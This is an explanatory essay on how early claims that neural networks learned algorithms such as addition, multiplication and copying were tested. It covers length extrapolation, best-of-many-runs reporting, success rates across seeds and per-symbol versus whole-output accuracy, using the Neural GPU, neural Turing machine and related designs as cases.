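# How early claims that neural networks learned algorithms were tested, 2014 to 2018, and how the tests have changed

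## How a claim of learned extrapolation is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that gives the right answer for every permitted input. Between 2014 and 2018, several research groups trained networks on short problems in copying, counting, sorting and arithmetic, and reported that the networks had learned the algorithm behind the examples. Their main evidence was extrapolation, meaning correct performance on problems longer or larger than any in the training data.

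### Why length is the usual test

Column addition works from right to left, adding two digits and a carry in each column, writing one digit and passing on a new carry. The steps don't depend on the length of the numbers, so someone who can add three-digit numbers this way can also add numbers with three thousand digits, given enough paper and time. If a network adds short numbers correctly but long ones wrongly, it was probably not using column addition on the short ones either. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, held that the hallmark of a compact learned program is that it works well beyond the range of the training data. They wanted to know whether a network that had learned to copy sequences of up to 20 items could copy 100.

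Testing a network on new problems of the same length as the training problems can't show whether it learned to extrapolate, because very different functions can give the same answers at that length. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (Trask, Hill and colleagues, 2018) trained small networks on about the simplest task possible, returning the number they were given. Most designs did well on numbers between −5 and 5, the range used in training, but their average error rose steeply on either side of it.

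Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to sort lists of 16 numbers, varying only the starting weights. All the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly, but on longer lists some still sorted almost perfectly and the rest failed. The failing networks had trouble with numbers that lie close together, which are rare in short random lists but common in long ones. They also failed on short lists of consecutive integers, so the flaw was already present at length 16, but random lists of that length rarely exposed it.

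In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) deliberately constructed a small machine for binary addition that reproduces every step of the correct procedure on numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. No amount of training data within three digits could distinguish it from the correct machine. It needs 14 internal states, compared with 11 for the correct machine.

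### The networks

The standard design of the period was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information. A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a state of fixed size from step to step. Most of the new designs added memory to a network like this.

The neural Turing machine of Graves and colleagues connects a network to an external memory, and the network learns which locations to focus on when it reads and writes. *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets* (Joulin and Mikolov, 2015) gives a recurrent network one or more stacks, which are memories that allow access only to the items at the top. The network learns when to push an item on and when to pop one off. *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) describes a neural stack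 and a neural queue that serve a similar purpose, but leave each stored item unchanged and give it a strength that later pops reduce. The Neural GPU, from *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), has no separate memory and repeatedly applies the same small local update to a grid that holds the whole input. The neural arithmetic logic unit of Trask and colleagues is a component for larger networks, designed to favour exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

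For the arithmetic unit, extrapolation mostly means handling larger numbers, while for the other designs it means handling longer strings. Trask and colleagues tested both. In one experiment, they trained on series of 10 handwritten digits and tested on series of up to 1000.

### The Neural GPU experiment

The Neural GPU had the most striking results of the group, and its experiment is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

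The task was to add or multiply two binary numbers of equal length. The numbers arrive one after the other, lowest bit first, so 5 + 14 is entered as 1010+0111 and the correct output is 11001. Kaiser and Sutskever chose this layout because it makes addition harder. If the bits arrived in matching pairs, a finite-state machine could add them with one bit of memory for the carry, and older methods could learn such a machine from examples.

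The network writes the input into its grid, runs one update step per input symbol, and reads the answer off the first column. Two 20-bit numbers and the sign between them make 41 symbols, so the network runs 41 steps. For two 2000-bit numbers, it runs 4001. It uses the same weights, about 30,000 of them, at every step, so a network trained on short numbers can accept long ones. The total computation grows roughly with the square of the input length, which is about what schoolbook multiplication needs. An ordinary recurrent network does too little computation for this because it does only a fixed amount per symbol.

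Kaiser and Sutskever trained their network on 10,000 random problems for each length up to 20 bits, about 200,000 in all. They started with short numbers and moved on to the next length once the network got most problems of the current length right. Then they tested it on numbers of up to 2000 bits. They did the same with a stack-augmented network (on addition only) and with an LSTM that had an attention mechanism, which lets a network look back at any part of the input. Each score is the percentage of test problems for which the network got every bit of the answer right.

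| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack-augmented network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition | 2000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100% | not run | 0% |
| Multiplication | 25 | 100% | not run | 0% |
| Multiplication | 200 | 100% | not run | 0% |
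| Multiplication | 2000 | 100% | not run | 0% |

Kaiser and Sutskever summed this up as "no single error" on any input they had tried.

The addition rows show why long tests are needed. The three networks are indistinguishable at 20 bits, but at 25 bits the LSTM already fails on a quarter of the problems, and the stack-augmented network starts to fail somewhere between 100 and 200 bits. The multiplication rows are less informative. The LSTM never learned to multiply at the training length, so its zeros at greater lengths don't measure extrapolation. The stack-augmented network isn't in the comparison, so these rows show how only one design extrapolates.

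### What the experimenters had to choose

An experiment of this kind requires at least six choices: the training lengths, the test lengths, the distribution of the test inputs (how the test problems are drawn), the measure of correctness, the number of training runs, and the selection rule. A training run is one complete training of a network from one random starting point. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) explains that these typically include the starting weights and often the order of the training data, and that there is no intuitive reason why one seed should be better than another. The selection rule determines which run, or which saved version of a network, is reported in the paper, and which data are used to select it.

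Here are the six choices for the Neural GPU and for the copying and reversing tasks of Grefenstette and colleagues, whose paper explains most of them unusually clearly.

| Choice | Neural GPU | Neural stack and queue |
|---|---|---|
| Training lengths | up to 20 bits per number | 8 to 64 symbols |
| Test lengths | up to 2000 bits per number | 65 to 128 symbols |
| Distribution of test inputs | random binary numbers | random symbols from a set of 128; 1000 sequences per test |
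| Measure of correctness | share of answers with every bit right | share of sequences with every symbol right; also the average share of a sequence produced before the first mistake |
| Number of runs | 729 per result, varying settings and seeds | a search over five learning rates, with two network sizes |
| Selection rule | best result obtained | best average prediction of the training data |

The rules for selecting which network to report affect the results differently. Grefenstette and colleagues chose their networks without looking at the long test sequences, and they note that in most cases this did not select the network that performed best. Their method can therefore understate the best performance obtained, while reporting the best result cannot.

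The choice of which runs to report affects how well a network appears to extrapolate, as two teams' results for addition with the stack-augmented network show. Joulin and Mikolov trained it on pairs of numbers with fewer than 20 digits in total, tested it on up to 60, and plotted an average over several runs. The network extrapolated, but the error bars were wide because some runs had overfitted. Kaiser and Sutskever trained the same design many times using its published code and reported the best result, as they did for their own network. Their table shows 100% at 25 bits and omits the runs that went wrong.

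Results for the same network design on the same task can also conflict. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) compares published tests in which LSTMs had to learn strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. In a 2001 test, networks trained on strings with up to 30 a's passed on strings with 1000. In a 2018 test, networks trained on up to 100 a's began to accept wrong strings at 256. The 2001 team counted a string as accepted if the network gave high values only to permitted next symbols, while the 2018 team trained a separate classifier to say yes or no. Because the training sets also differed, these two results can't be used to tell which network was better at counting.

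### Three claims of different strength

"The Neural GPU learns multiplication" could mean three things, each requiring different evidence: that at least one trained network multiplies long numbers, that training usually produces such a network, or that the network correctly multiplies every pair of numbers.

One good run is enough to show that some trained network extrapolates. It shows that the architecture can represent a solution and that training can find it. The claim still holds if the experimenter makes hundreds of runs, provided they choose the best run on one set of problems and test it on another. Bethard counts choosing the best random seed on separate validation data among the safe uses of seeds.

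Testing the claim that training usually produces a network that extrapolates requires a success rate, the fraction of all runs that pass a stated criterion. The best run doesn't show how often training succeeds. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained about 15 networks with different seeds on each of 13 tasks, and counted a run as successful if it got more than 99% of problems entirely right. At the original size, 70% of runs passed on the training data and 41% on much longer problems. With a larger grid state, 99% passed on the training data but only 53% on the longer problems, so about half of these larger networks learned the short problems and did not extrapolate. Kaiser and Sutskever had themselves reported that only a few of their runs got through 2000 bits without error. Their table therefore supports the claim that some trained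 network extrapolates, but not the claim that training usually produces one.

Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, made the same kind of count for the neural arithmetic logic unit and its parts. Across 4800 experiments, they found that consistent extrapolation was hard to learn, especially for multiplication. A recent count in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) looks much better, but it includes only runs that had fitted the training data. Of 30 such networks trained on lengths 1 to 40, 27 extrapolated when tested on 32 random inputs at every length from 41 to 500. The success rate over all runs can only be the same or lower.

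Price and colleagues require a true algorithm to work on "all conceivable inputs", which is also what people ordinarily mean by knowing how to multiply. A test score can't establish this, because there are about 10 to the power 1204 pairs of 2000-bit numbers and a test samples only a handful. If a network answers 1000 random problems without a mistake, the usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 3 in 1000 problems drawn the same way. It could still fail on whole families of problems that random drawing almost never produces, such as sums with long carries, on which Price and colleagues found that otherwise near-perfect Neural GPUs failed. It could also fail at any length beyond the longest one tested.

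*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a network that has learned to add 16-digit numbers should also manage 100, 1000 or a million digits, and that any accuracy below 100% proves it has not learned the rule at all. This is the right standard for a claim about every input, but it seems too harsh as a test of what the network has learned internally. On one counting task, Joulin and Mikolov's stack-augmented network handled only 43.3% of the lengths they tried. When they rounded its push and pop decisions to all-or-nothing values at test time, it handled all of them. The network had apparently learned something close to the right procedure, but small numerical errors had accumulated as it ran.

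Lan and colleagues point out that a claim about every input has to be established by analysing the network itself. Papazov and colleagues show why testing on longer inputs cannot replace this analysis. They consider machines that, like a Turing machine, move over an unlimited grid and read and write symbols. They prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can take any two such machines and return a length L such that, if the machines agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on all inputs. A safe test length may exist for a particular pair, but no general method can find it.

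Papazov and colleagues trained networks to control machines of this kind, extracted a small table of states and transitions from each network, and proved that the tables add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. Applying the proof to the trained networks requires a further assumption, roughly that a network's internal values never drift far enough to change its next action. The evidence for that assumption is again a finite number of tests.

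## Reporting the best of many training runs

The perfect Neural GPU scores came out of a search over hundreds of networks. Kaiser and Sutskever picked six settings of the training procedure, allowed three values for each, and trained one network for every combination. That makes 3^6 = 729 networks per reported result. Two of the settings matter for almost any neural network: the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, and the scale of the random starting weights. The other four belong to their own recipe:

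- the share of correct answers a network must reach before training moves on to longer numbers
- the rate of dropout, a technique that blanks out a small random part of the network's state
- the amount of random noise added to each weight update
- the speed of "relaxation", in which a network starts out with several separate sets of weights (often six) and training slowly pulls them together into one

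Each of the 729 networks also had its own seed.

Results varied widely between networks. Many could usually handle 40 or even 200 bits, but only a few got through 2000 bits without error. Performance also depended heavily on the task and the training method. On plain copying, every network learned quickly and extrapolated perfectly. Neural GPUs of the standard size had trouble learning even short multiplication without relaxation, and the few that learned it did not extrapolate. With relaxation, almost all 729 networks fitted the training data. Dropout was necessary for multiplying 2000-bit numbers.

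Kaiser and Sutskever ran the published code of the rival stack-augmented network the same number of times, 729, but changed only the random seed between runs. The two searches are therefore less comparable than their equal size suggests. A bad learning rate could ruin a third of the Neural GPU runs without affecting the rest. The stack network's runs all used the published settings, so the whole search depended on how well those settings suited the task. Joulin and Mikolov, who invented the stack network, had also needed repeated attempts. They found that ordinary training often failed on the more complex patterns, so they added a search by random restarts, and the runs they averaged for binary addition included such restarts.

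Best-of-N reporting means training N networks and publishing the best score. It makes a failure more informative than a success. If the best of 729 stack networks gets 0% of 200-bit additions right, then all 729 got 0%, and with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.4% of further runs with those settings would do better. If the best of 729 Neural GPUs gets 100%, this shows only that at least one of them did.

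### The chance that a search finds a success

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all N runs fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For small p, this chance grows almost in proportion to N at first and then flattens out near 100%.

Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues, including Kaiser and Sutskever, give a value of p for the Neural GPU in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015). They added random noise to the gradient, the quantity that determines which way training moves each weight. The variance of the noise shrinks as training goes on, in proportion to 1/(1 + t)^0.55 at step t. To measure the effect of the noise, they trained Neural GPUs to multiply 20-bit numbers, tested them on 200-bit numbers, and counted how many of 7290 runs stayed below various error rates.

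| Error on 200-bit multiplication | Runs without noise | Runs with noise |
|---|---|---|
| below 1% | 28 | 58 |
| below 2% | 90 | 159 |
| below 3% | 172 | 282 |
| below 5% | 387 | 570 |

Without noise, 28 of 7290 runs succeeded, so p = 0.38%. The probability of at least one success in 729 runs is then 1 − (1 − 0.0038)^729, or about 94%. For five runs it is about 2%. An even chance of success requires 181 runs, and the first success takes 260 on average. The criterion here is also easier to meet than the one in Kaiser and Sutskever's table, which shows no errors at ten times the length. They wrote that "a significant fraction" of their networks worked well on 200 bits. They must have meant a looser standard than 1% error, because even with noise more than nine runs in ten had an error of 5% or more.

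Neelakantan and colleagues made a similar count for the neural random-access machine, a network that can store data in memory and follow pointers. The network had to find the value of the k-th item in a linked list scattered through memory. They took the three best settings from an earlier large search, trained 100 networks with each, and counted the runs that reached 100% accuracy. Without gradient noise, 4 of 300 runs succeeded (1.3%); with it, 34 of 300 did (11.3%). They describe no separate test on longer lists, so these rates measure only how often the networks learned the task, not how often they extrapolated. The table below applies the formula to all four rates.

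| Chance of at least one success | 1 run | 5 runs | 15 runs | 100 runs | 729 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural GPU, no noise | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 32% | 94% |
| Neural GPU, with noise | 0.8% | 3.9% | 11% | 55% | 99.7% |
| Random-access machine, no noise | 1.3% | 6.5% | 18% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| Random-access machine, with noise | 11.3% | 45% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The four methods look the same in the last column. Gradient noise doubled the number of good multipliers, but the doubling shows up only in a count over thousands of runs. An experimenter who ran 729 networks with noise and 729 without, and published the best of each, would most likely have found a good one in both groups and concluded that noise made no difference. Five runs of each would most likely have produced no good multiplier in either group.

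Neelakantan and colleagues saw the same effect with the Neural Programmer, a network that answers questions about tables by chaining built-in operations. On tables with five columns, the selected networks scored 95.3% without noise and 98.7% with it. They note that the gap was much larger before they carefully selected the settings. On an easier version with a single column, 1 of 216 runs reached perfect accuracy without noise, and 9 of 216 did with it.

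The 7290 runs mixed different seeds with different settings, so p = 0.38% is an average over good and bad settings and may not be the success rate of any one of them. For the random-access machine with noise, the three settings had success rates of 5%, 22% and 7%, even though all three had been selected by an earlier search.

The mixing matters little to an experimenter who runs every setting once, but a lot to one who runs a single setting several times. Suppose all 28 successes came from one tenth of the settings, so that p was 3.8% within that tenth and zero elsewhere. A search that runs every setting once would still succeed about 94% of the time. In general, the formula slightly understates the chance for such a search, because for a given average p, the probability that every run fails is highest when all settings are equally good. But someone who picked one setting and ran it five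 times would have an 18% chance with a good setting and none with a bad one. The 2% figure for five runs is therefore only a rough guide to a second laboratory's chances. If the first laboratory had published the winning settings, the second would probably do better than 2%, though nobody can tell how much better without rerunning those settings with new seeds.

### Choosing the winner by its score on long problems

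A search also needs a selection rule. For the stack network, Kaiser and Sutskever state that they report the best result obtained. For the Neural GPU, they say only that each result came from a grid search. They don't specify which score they used to rank the 729 networks, whether they ranked them on the same problems that produced the published percentages, how many problems there were at each length, or whether all the scores for a task came from a single network. They almost certainly ranked the networks by performance on long numbers, because almost all 729 fitted the short ones and scores on short problems would hardly have differed.

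If an experimenter uses the same long problems to choose the best network and to calculate its published score, the score is likely to be too high. Suppose 20 networks each get 1% of 2000-bit problems wrong, and the experimenter tests each on 100 problems. Each network has a 37% chance of making no mistakes (0.99^100), so about seven of the 20 will look perfect. The remedy is to test the chosen network again on new problems, which takes little effort in arithmetic because an ordinary program can generate as many problems and answers as needed.

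Retesting the best network corrects its score but doesn't make another training run more likely to succeed. Even if that network passes every fresh test, someone who trains a Neural GPU once still has the odds shown in the one-run column of the table above.

Choosing by long-input score also requires the right answers to long problems. These are easy to get for addition and multiplication, where nobody needs a neural network to find them. Easy-to-hard generalization, solving hard problems after training only on easy ones, would be most useful where people can check easy answers but have no hard answers to check against. There, an experimenter with 729 trained networks could not tell which few to trust. If "a few" means at most seven, picking at random among networks that all fit the short problems would have less than a 1% chance of finding one that handles 2000 bits.

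The procedure that produced the 2000-bit multiplier therefore used some information about long problems, though only a little. Choosing one network out of 729 takes at most log2(729), or about 9.5 bits, far less than 30,000 weights can hold. The network learned almost entirely from the short problems, and the search did not supply the multiplication algorithm. But the choice of network did determine whether the published one extrapolated.

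Grefenstette and colleagues chose their neural stacks and queues without looking at long sequences. They ranked the networks by average training perplexity, which is lower when a network gives more probability to the correct next symbol. Anyone with the same training data could apply this rule, although it usually missed the best network.

The rule still worked reasonably well because most bad runs already made mistakes at the training lengths. Across the five tasks, nine of the selected memory networks got every sequence of training length entirely right, and all nine also got every sequence right at the longer test lengths, which went up to twice the training maximum. On multiplication, however, nearly all Neural GPUs learned the short problems, and most went wrong only on longer ones. Selecting runs by their results on short problems therefore does more harm when failures don't show up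 on those problems.

Combining networks might avoid the need to choose one. Kaiser and Sutskever observed that averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect extrapolation on binary tasks, but they don't specify how they picked the five. If they drew them at random from all 729, this would be a more impressive result than the one in their table, because picking the networks wouldn't require answers to long problems. The result adds much less if they picked from networks that had already done well on long numbers.

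### What the best run is good for

Kaiser and Sutskever have a good defence, because they disclosed the size of the search and the settings it covered, listed the small number of fully successful networks among the things that did not work well, and asked how to make more networks succeed. They also gave the stack network 729 attempts, which is more generous treatment than most rival methods get in papers introducing a new one.

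Their main claim was also one that a single success could establish, and they knew of no earlier network that had learned to multiply numbers much longer than those in its training. The other 728 runs don't weaken that claim. They also matter little to someone who simply wants a working multiplier, for whom they are part of the work of producing it.

The result can mislead readers who take it as a description of what the design normally does. The abstract reports training "the Neural GPU" on numbers of up to 20 bits and observing no errors, but it doesn't mention the search. Someone who read only the abstract and the table would reasonably expect their own network to work on the first attempt.

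Some people who reimplemented the neural Turing machine had trouble training it. Graves and colleagues had listed the sizes of their networks and memories and the learning rates, but they didn't say how many training runs they did or how they chose which to report, and they released no code. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) looked at seven open-source versions written by others. Several sometimes failed during training when the gradients stopped being valid numbers. Others learned slowly or came with no information about how fast they learned.

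Collier and Beel traced much of the difficulty to the contents of the memory at the start of each sequence. Graves and colleagues had said only that they reset the memory to "bias values". Five of the seven open-source versions filled it with random numbers. When Collier and Beel did the same in their own version, the network failed to solve the copying task in the time allowed. When they set every location to 10^−6, it solved the task about 3.5 times faster than when it had to learn the starting contents. On a recall task, the network was 5.3 times faster with constant starting contents than with random ones. An experimenter who used random numbers, the most common choice, might well have concluded that the original claim was false, and running more seeds would not have helped much.

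With the constant start, Collier and Beel's machine learned all three tasks they tried at about the speed that Graves and colleagues had reported. They trained each network ten times and plotted the median error. When that median is near zero, at least six of the ten runs were too, so it describes the typical run far better than a best score does, although up to four runs may have failed. Collier and Beel tested at the same lengths they trained on, up to 20 items for copying, so they confirmed that the machine learns to copy but did not measure how often it extrapolates to longer sequences.

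### Success rates in place of best scores

Price and colleagues counted successful runs because they wanted to improve the Neural GPU step by step, and random variation between seeds hid the effect of most changes. They tested the standard design and modified versions with about 15 seeds on each of 13 tasks, or roughly 195 runs for each version. The table gives the percentage of runs that met their 99% criterion at two network sizes, where size is the number of values stored in each grid cell.

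| Version of the Neural GPU | Training problems, 24 values | Training problems, 128 values | Longer problems, 24 values | Longer problems, 128 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 99% | 41% | 53% |
| Without clipping of internal values | 58% | 99% | 29% | 45% |
| Without dropout | 83% | 100% | 35% | 46% |
| Without relaxation | 67% | 77% | 44% | 62% |
| With gradient noise | 72% | 100% | 43% | 53% |
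| With batch normalization | 85% | 100% | 26% | 24% |
| With residual connections in place of gates | 20% | 91% | 16% | 18% |

Doubling the size of the standard version again, to 256 values, raised its success rate on training problems to 100%, but its rate on longer problems stayed at 53%. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales a network's internal values during training, helped the smaller networks learn the short problems but made them much less likely to extrapolate. Because it improved results on short problems, an experimenter who tuned the design on those problems would have adopted it.

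Some of these results seem to conflict with the earlier papers. Neelakantan and colleagues had found that gradient noise doubled the number of good multipliers, but here it raised the success rate on longer problems by only two percentage points at one size and not at all at the other. Kaiser and Sutskever had called relaxation crucial for learning multiplication, yet networks without it extrapolated at least as often here. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Price and colleagues averaged over 13 tasks, most of them presumably easier than multiplication. A technique that helps only a few runs on the hardest task would barely change that average. Also, with 195 runs per cell, two success rates near 50% must differ by about ten points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so the relaxation result at the larger size (62% against 53%) is suggestive at best.

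An average success rate of 41% over tasks could mean that training succeeds on each task for about 41% of seeds, or that it always succeeds on about five tasks and never on the other eight. Only the first would be a reason to run more seeds. Price and colleagues trained networks from 1121 seeds on a single task, decimal addition, and graded each network by the length of carry it could handle.

Madsen and Johansen extended the counting of successful runs with an explicit pass mark for tasks whose answers are real numbers and a margin of error for the success rate. Earlier work on the neural arithmetic logic unit had compared the average squared error of single trained networks. It is hard to tell from this average whether a network has found the right procedure, with slight rounding errors, or a wrong one that happens to come close.

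In their task, the network receives 100 numbers and has to add up two overlapping groups of 25, then add, subtract, multiply or divide the two sums. A perfect solution requires certain weights to be exactly 0, 1 or −1. To set the pass mark, Madsen and Johansen took this perfect solution, shifted the weights that form the two sums by 0.00001, and calculated the resulting average squared error. A run passes if its error on 10,000 test problems is smaller than that. The training numbers lay between 1 and 2 and the test numbers between 2 and 6. Within each run, they chose which saved version of the network to use by its score on numbers from the training range, so the extrapolation test did not affect the choice.

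They trained each design with 100 seeds. The table compares the complete unit, which has to learn whether to add or multiply, with simpler networks built from its parts, for which the experimenter has already made that choice. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Operation | Complete neural arithmetic logic unit | Network built for that kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 14% (9–22%) | 100% (96–100%) |
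| Subtraction | 14% (9–22%) | 100% (96–100%) |
| Multiplication | 0% (0–4%) | 31% (23–41%) |
| Division | 0% (0–4%) | 0% (0–4%) |

These figures look hard to reconcile with the abstract of Trask and colleagues, who reported networks "often extrapolating orders of magnitude beyond trained numerical ranges". Madsen and Johansen nevertheless wrote that their results did not differ from the original ones and only showed how sensitive the unit is to its starting weights. They could be right, because a method can fail in all of 100 runs and still produce a perfect best run in a larger search. The intervals come from a standard formula for proportions, which for zero successes in n runs gives an upper limit of 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 3.7% when n is 100. If the true success rate were 0.38%, as for the Neural GPU without noise, 100 runs would produce no successes 68% of the time, and a search of 729 runs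 would produce at least one 94% of the time.

The success rate also depends heavily on the task. In *Neural Arithmetic Units*, Madsen and Johansen (2020) tried a smaller multiplication problem than in their earlier test, with four inputs instead of 100. The complete unit passed in 26 of 100 runs, and a new multiplication unit they designed passed in 94. They found that the complete unit was so unreliable because its choice between adding and multiplying was close to random, and once a network had settled on the wrong operation, it received no training signal to correct it.

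Counting successes over many runs takes a lot of computing. Each of Madsen and Johansen's runs took about six hours on one processor core, so their 4800 experiments used more than three years of single-core computing. Other groups used less. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2022) compared three papers that had used versions of this task. One used 100 seeds and the others used 10 each. The papers also used different number ranges and between 50,000 and 5 million training steps. Five successes in 10 seeds are compatible with any true success rate from 24% to 76%, which is too wide a range to rank two designs unless one almost always works and the other almost never does.

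For their own benchmark, Mistry and colleagues adopted Madsen and Johansen's pass mark and used 25 seeds. Their survey also describes iNALU, a successor to the arithmetic unit, for which a single run can include several starts. If the training error stops improving, the training program discards the weights and starts again from new random ones. Each run is in effect a best-of-N search, but it selects by training error, so it doesn't need answers to hard problems. The success rate of such a design fairly describes what its user will get, but it can't be compared directly with that of a network that had only one start.

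Researchers can also treat a low success rate as a defect to repair. In their first experiments, Grefenstette and colleagues had to keep restarting the neural stack with new seeds until one run learned quickly. They then found a likely cause by working through the equations. If the random starting weights favoured popping over pushing, the network removed each item from the stack almost as soon as it had stored it, so training provided no signal that keeping the item would have been useful. They set one starting value to −1 to discourage popping. On short copying problems, the network then learned the right behaviour with every seed they tried, and they could reproduce their results without restarts.

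Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, simplified the Neural GPU, gave it gates that can copy information from neighbouring cells, and replaced its smooth internal functions with ones that reach their limits exactly. They trained five networks of the old design and five of the new one on 20-bit multiplication and showed the results of every run. On 200-bit numbers, all five new networks came close to 100% accuracy, while only some of the old ones reached 90%. Their measure of accuracy was more lenient than Kaiser and Sutskever's.

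Five runs are enough to show a difference this large. If the new design worked only 55% of the time, all five runs would succeed in about 5% of such experiments, so the true success rate is probably higher. Reporting every run also lets readers check claims about the runs. Freivalds and Liepins write in their introduction that all their trained networks extrapolate to inputs 100 times longer with less than 1% error. In their results, all five networks exceeded 90% accuracy at that length, but only two exceeded 99%.

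Readers can't tell from the five final runs how many runs came before them. Freivalds and Liepins tested the contribution of each new feature by removing it and measuring accuracy on 200-bit problems. Networks without the new internal functions fitted the training set easily but did poorly on the 200-bit problems, so only the long problems exposed the difference. If similar comparisons guided the design from the start, Freivalds and Liepins chose the architecture partly by its accuracy on long problems, even though they didn't use that accuracy to choose among the five networks.

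## What counted as a correct answer

Freivalds and Liepins measured per-symbol accuracy, the share of output bits that a network gets right. Kaiser and Sutskever had measured whole-output accuracy, the share of answers with every bit right. On long answers, the same network can have near-perfect per-symbol accuracy but whole-output accuracy close to zero.

Multiplying two 2000-bit numbers gives an answer of up to 4000 bits. If a network's per-symbol accuracy is 99.9% and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 4000 bits right is 0.999^4000, or about 2%. The table gives the expected whole-output accuracy for other error rates and lengths, under the same assumption.

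| Per-symbol accuracy | 40-symbol answers | 400-symbol answers | 4000-symbol answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 67% | 2% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 96% | 67% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% | 96% | 67% |
| 99.999% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

Whole-output accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is right, so it falls with length even if the network's error rate per symbol stays the same. A falling score therefore doesn't by itself show that the network's method has broken down. In Kaiser and Sutskever's comparison, the best stack-augmented network added 88% of 100-bit pairs correctly. At the same error rate per bit, it would have added about 77% of 200-bit pairs correctly (0.88 squared). It got none right, so its method did break down somewhere between the two lengths.

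### Errors come in clusters

Real errors are rarely independent, so whole-output accuracy can't be calculated from per-symbol accuracy alone. A network with 99.9% per-symbol accuracy makes an average of four mistakes per 4000-symbol answer. Its whole-output accuracy is 0% if every answer contains exactly four mistakes, but 99.9% if one answer in a thousand is entirely wrong and the rest are correct.

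Mistakes cluster for several reasons. Many networks produce their answer one symbol at a time, using their earlier output as input, so one mistake can make everything after it wrong. Experimenters can prevent this by supplying the correct earlier symbols, but that makes the test easier. A wrong carry can also cause errors in a run of neighbouring digits, and some inputs are much harder for a network than others of the same length.

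Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) reported both measures in *Universal Transformers*. Their Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer has a fixed stack of different layers. They trained it to copy, reverse and add strings of 40 decimal digits, and tested it on strings of 400.

| Network | Copying: digits right | Copying: whole strings right | Reversing: digits right | Reversing: whole strings right | Addition: digits right | Addition: whole strings right |
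|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45% | 9% | 66% | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| Transformer | 53% | 3% | 13% | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 91% | 35% | 96% | 46% | 34% | 2% |

The Universal Transformer got 96% of digits right when reversing 400-digit strings, and it reversed 46% of the strings perfectly. If its errors had been independent, it would have reversed only about one string in 12 million perfectly. The strings it got wrong must have had about 30 wrong digits each, on average.

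The choice of measure can also change which network looks better. On copying, the ordinary transformer gets more single digits right than the LSTM (53% to 45%) but fewer whole strings (3% to 9%). Guessing gets one digit in ten right, so the addition scores of 7% and 8% are no better than chance. For binary answers, guessing gets half the bits right, so a per-symbol score of 50% is not evidence of learning.

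Some of the whole-string scores look odd if every test string was 400 digits long. A transformer that gets only 13% of digits right seems unlikely to reverse 6% of such strings perfectly. Perhaps 400 was the maximum length, and the lengths were spread evenly up to it. About a tenth of the test strings would then have been no longer than the training strings, which would account for most of the LSTM's scores of 9% and 11%.

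Dehghani and colleagues also list perfect scores for the Neural GPU on all three tasks, and note that it needed a special training schedule that the other networks did not get. They credit these scores to Kaiser and Sutskever, whose main results were for binary digits and who found that decimal digits made performance worse. The Neural GPU's scores may therefore not be directly comparable with the others.

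### How the early papers kept score

Graves and colleagues reported errors in bits per sequence. The error on each output bit is −log2 of the probability the network gave to the correct value, and the error on a sequence is the sum over all its output bits. A 50/50 guess adds 1 bit to the error, a confident correct answer adds almost nothing, and a confident mistake can add 10 bits or more.

This measure gives only a loose upper limit on the number of wrong answers. An output bit is wrong only if the network gave its correct value a probability of one half or less, so every wrong bit adds at least 1 to the loss. An average loss of 0.1 bits per sequence therefore means that at most 10% of sequences contain a mistake. In one task, the network saw a list of items and then had to produce the item that followed a given one. After training on lists of up to six items, one version of the neural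 Turing machine had an average loss below 1 bit on lists of 15, compared with 18 for guessing. But a loss just under 1 could come from one barely wrong bit in nearly every answer, or from a badly wrong answer in one case out of twenty.

Graves and colleagues trained a network to copy sequences of up to 20 items, then showed pictures of single outputs at lengths 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120. The outputs up to length 50 contained very few mistakes. At length 120, the network wrote one item twice, which pushed every later item back one place. The researchers called this output "subjectively close to a correct copy", although its loss was high.

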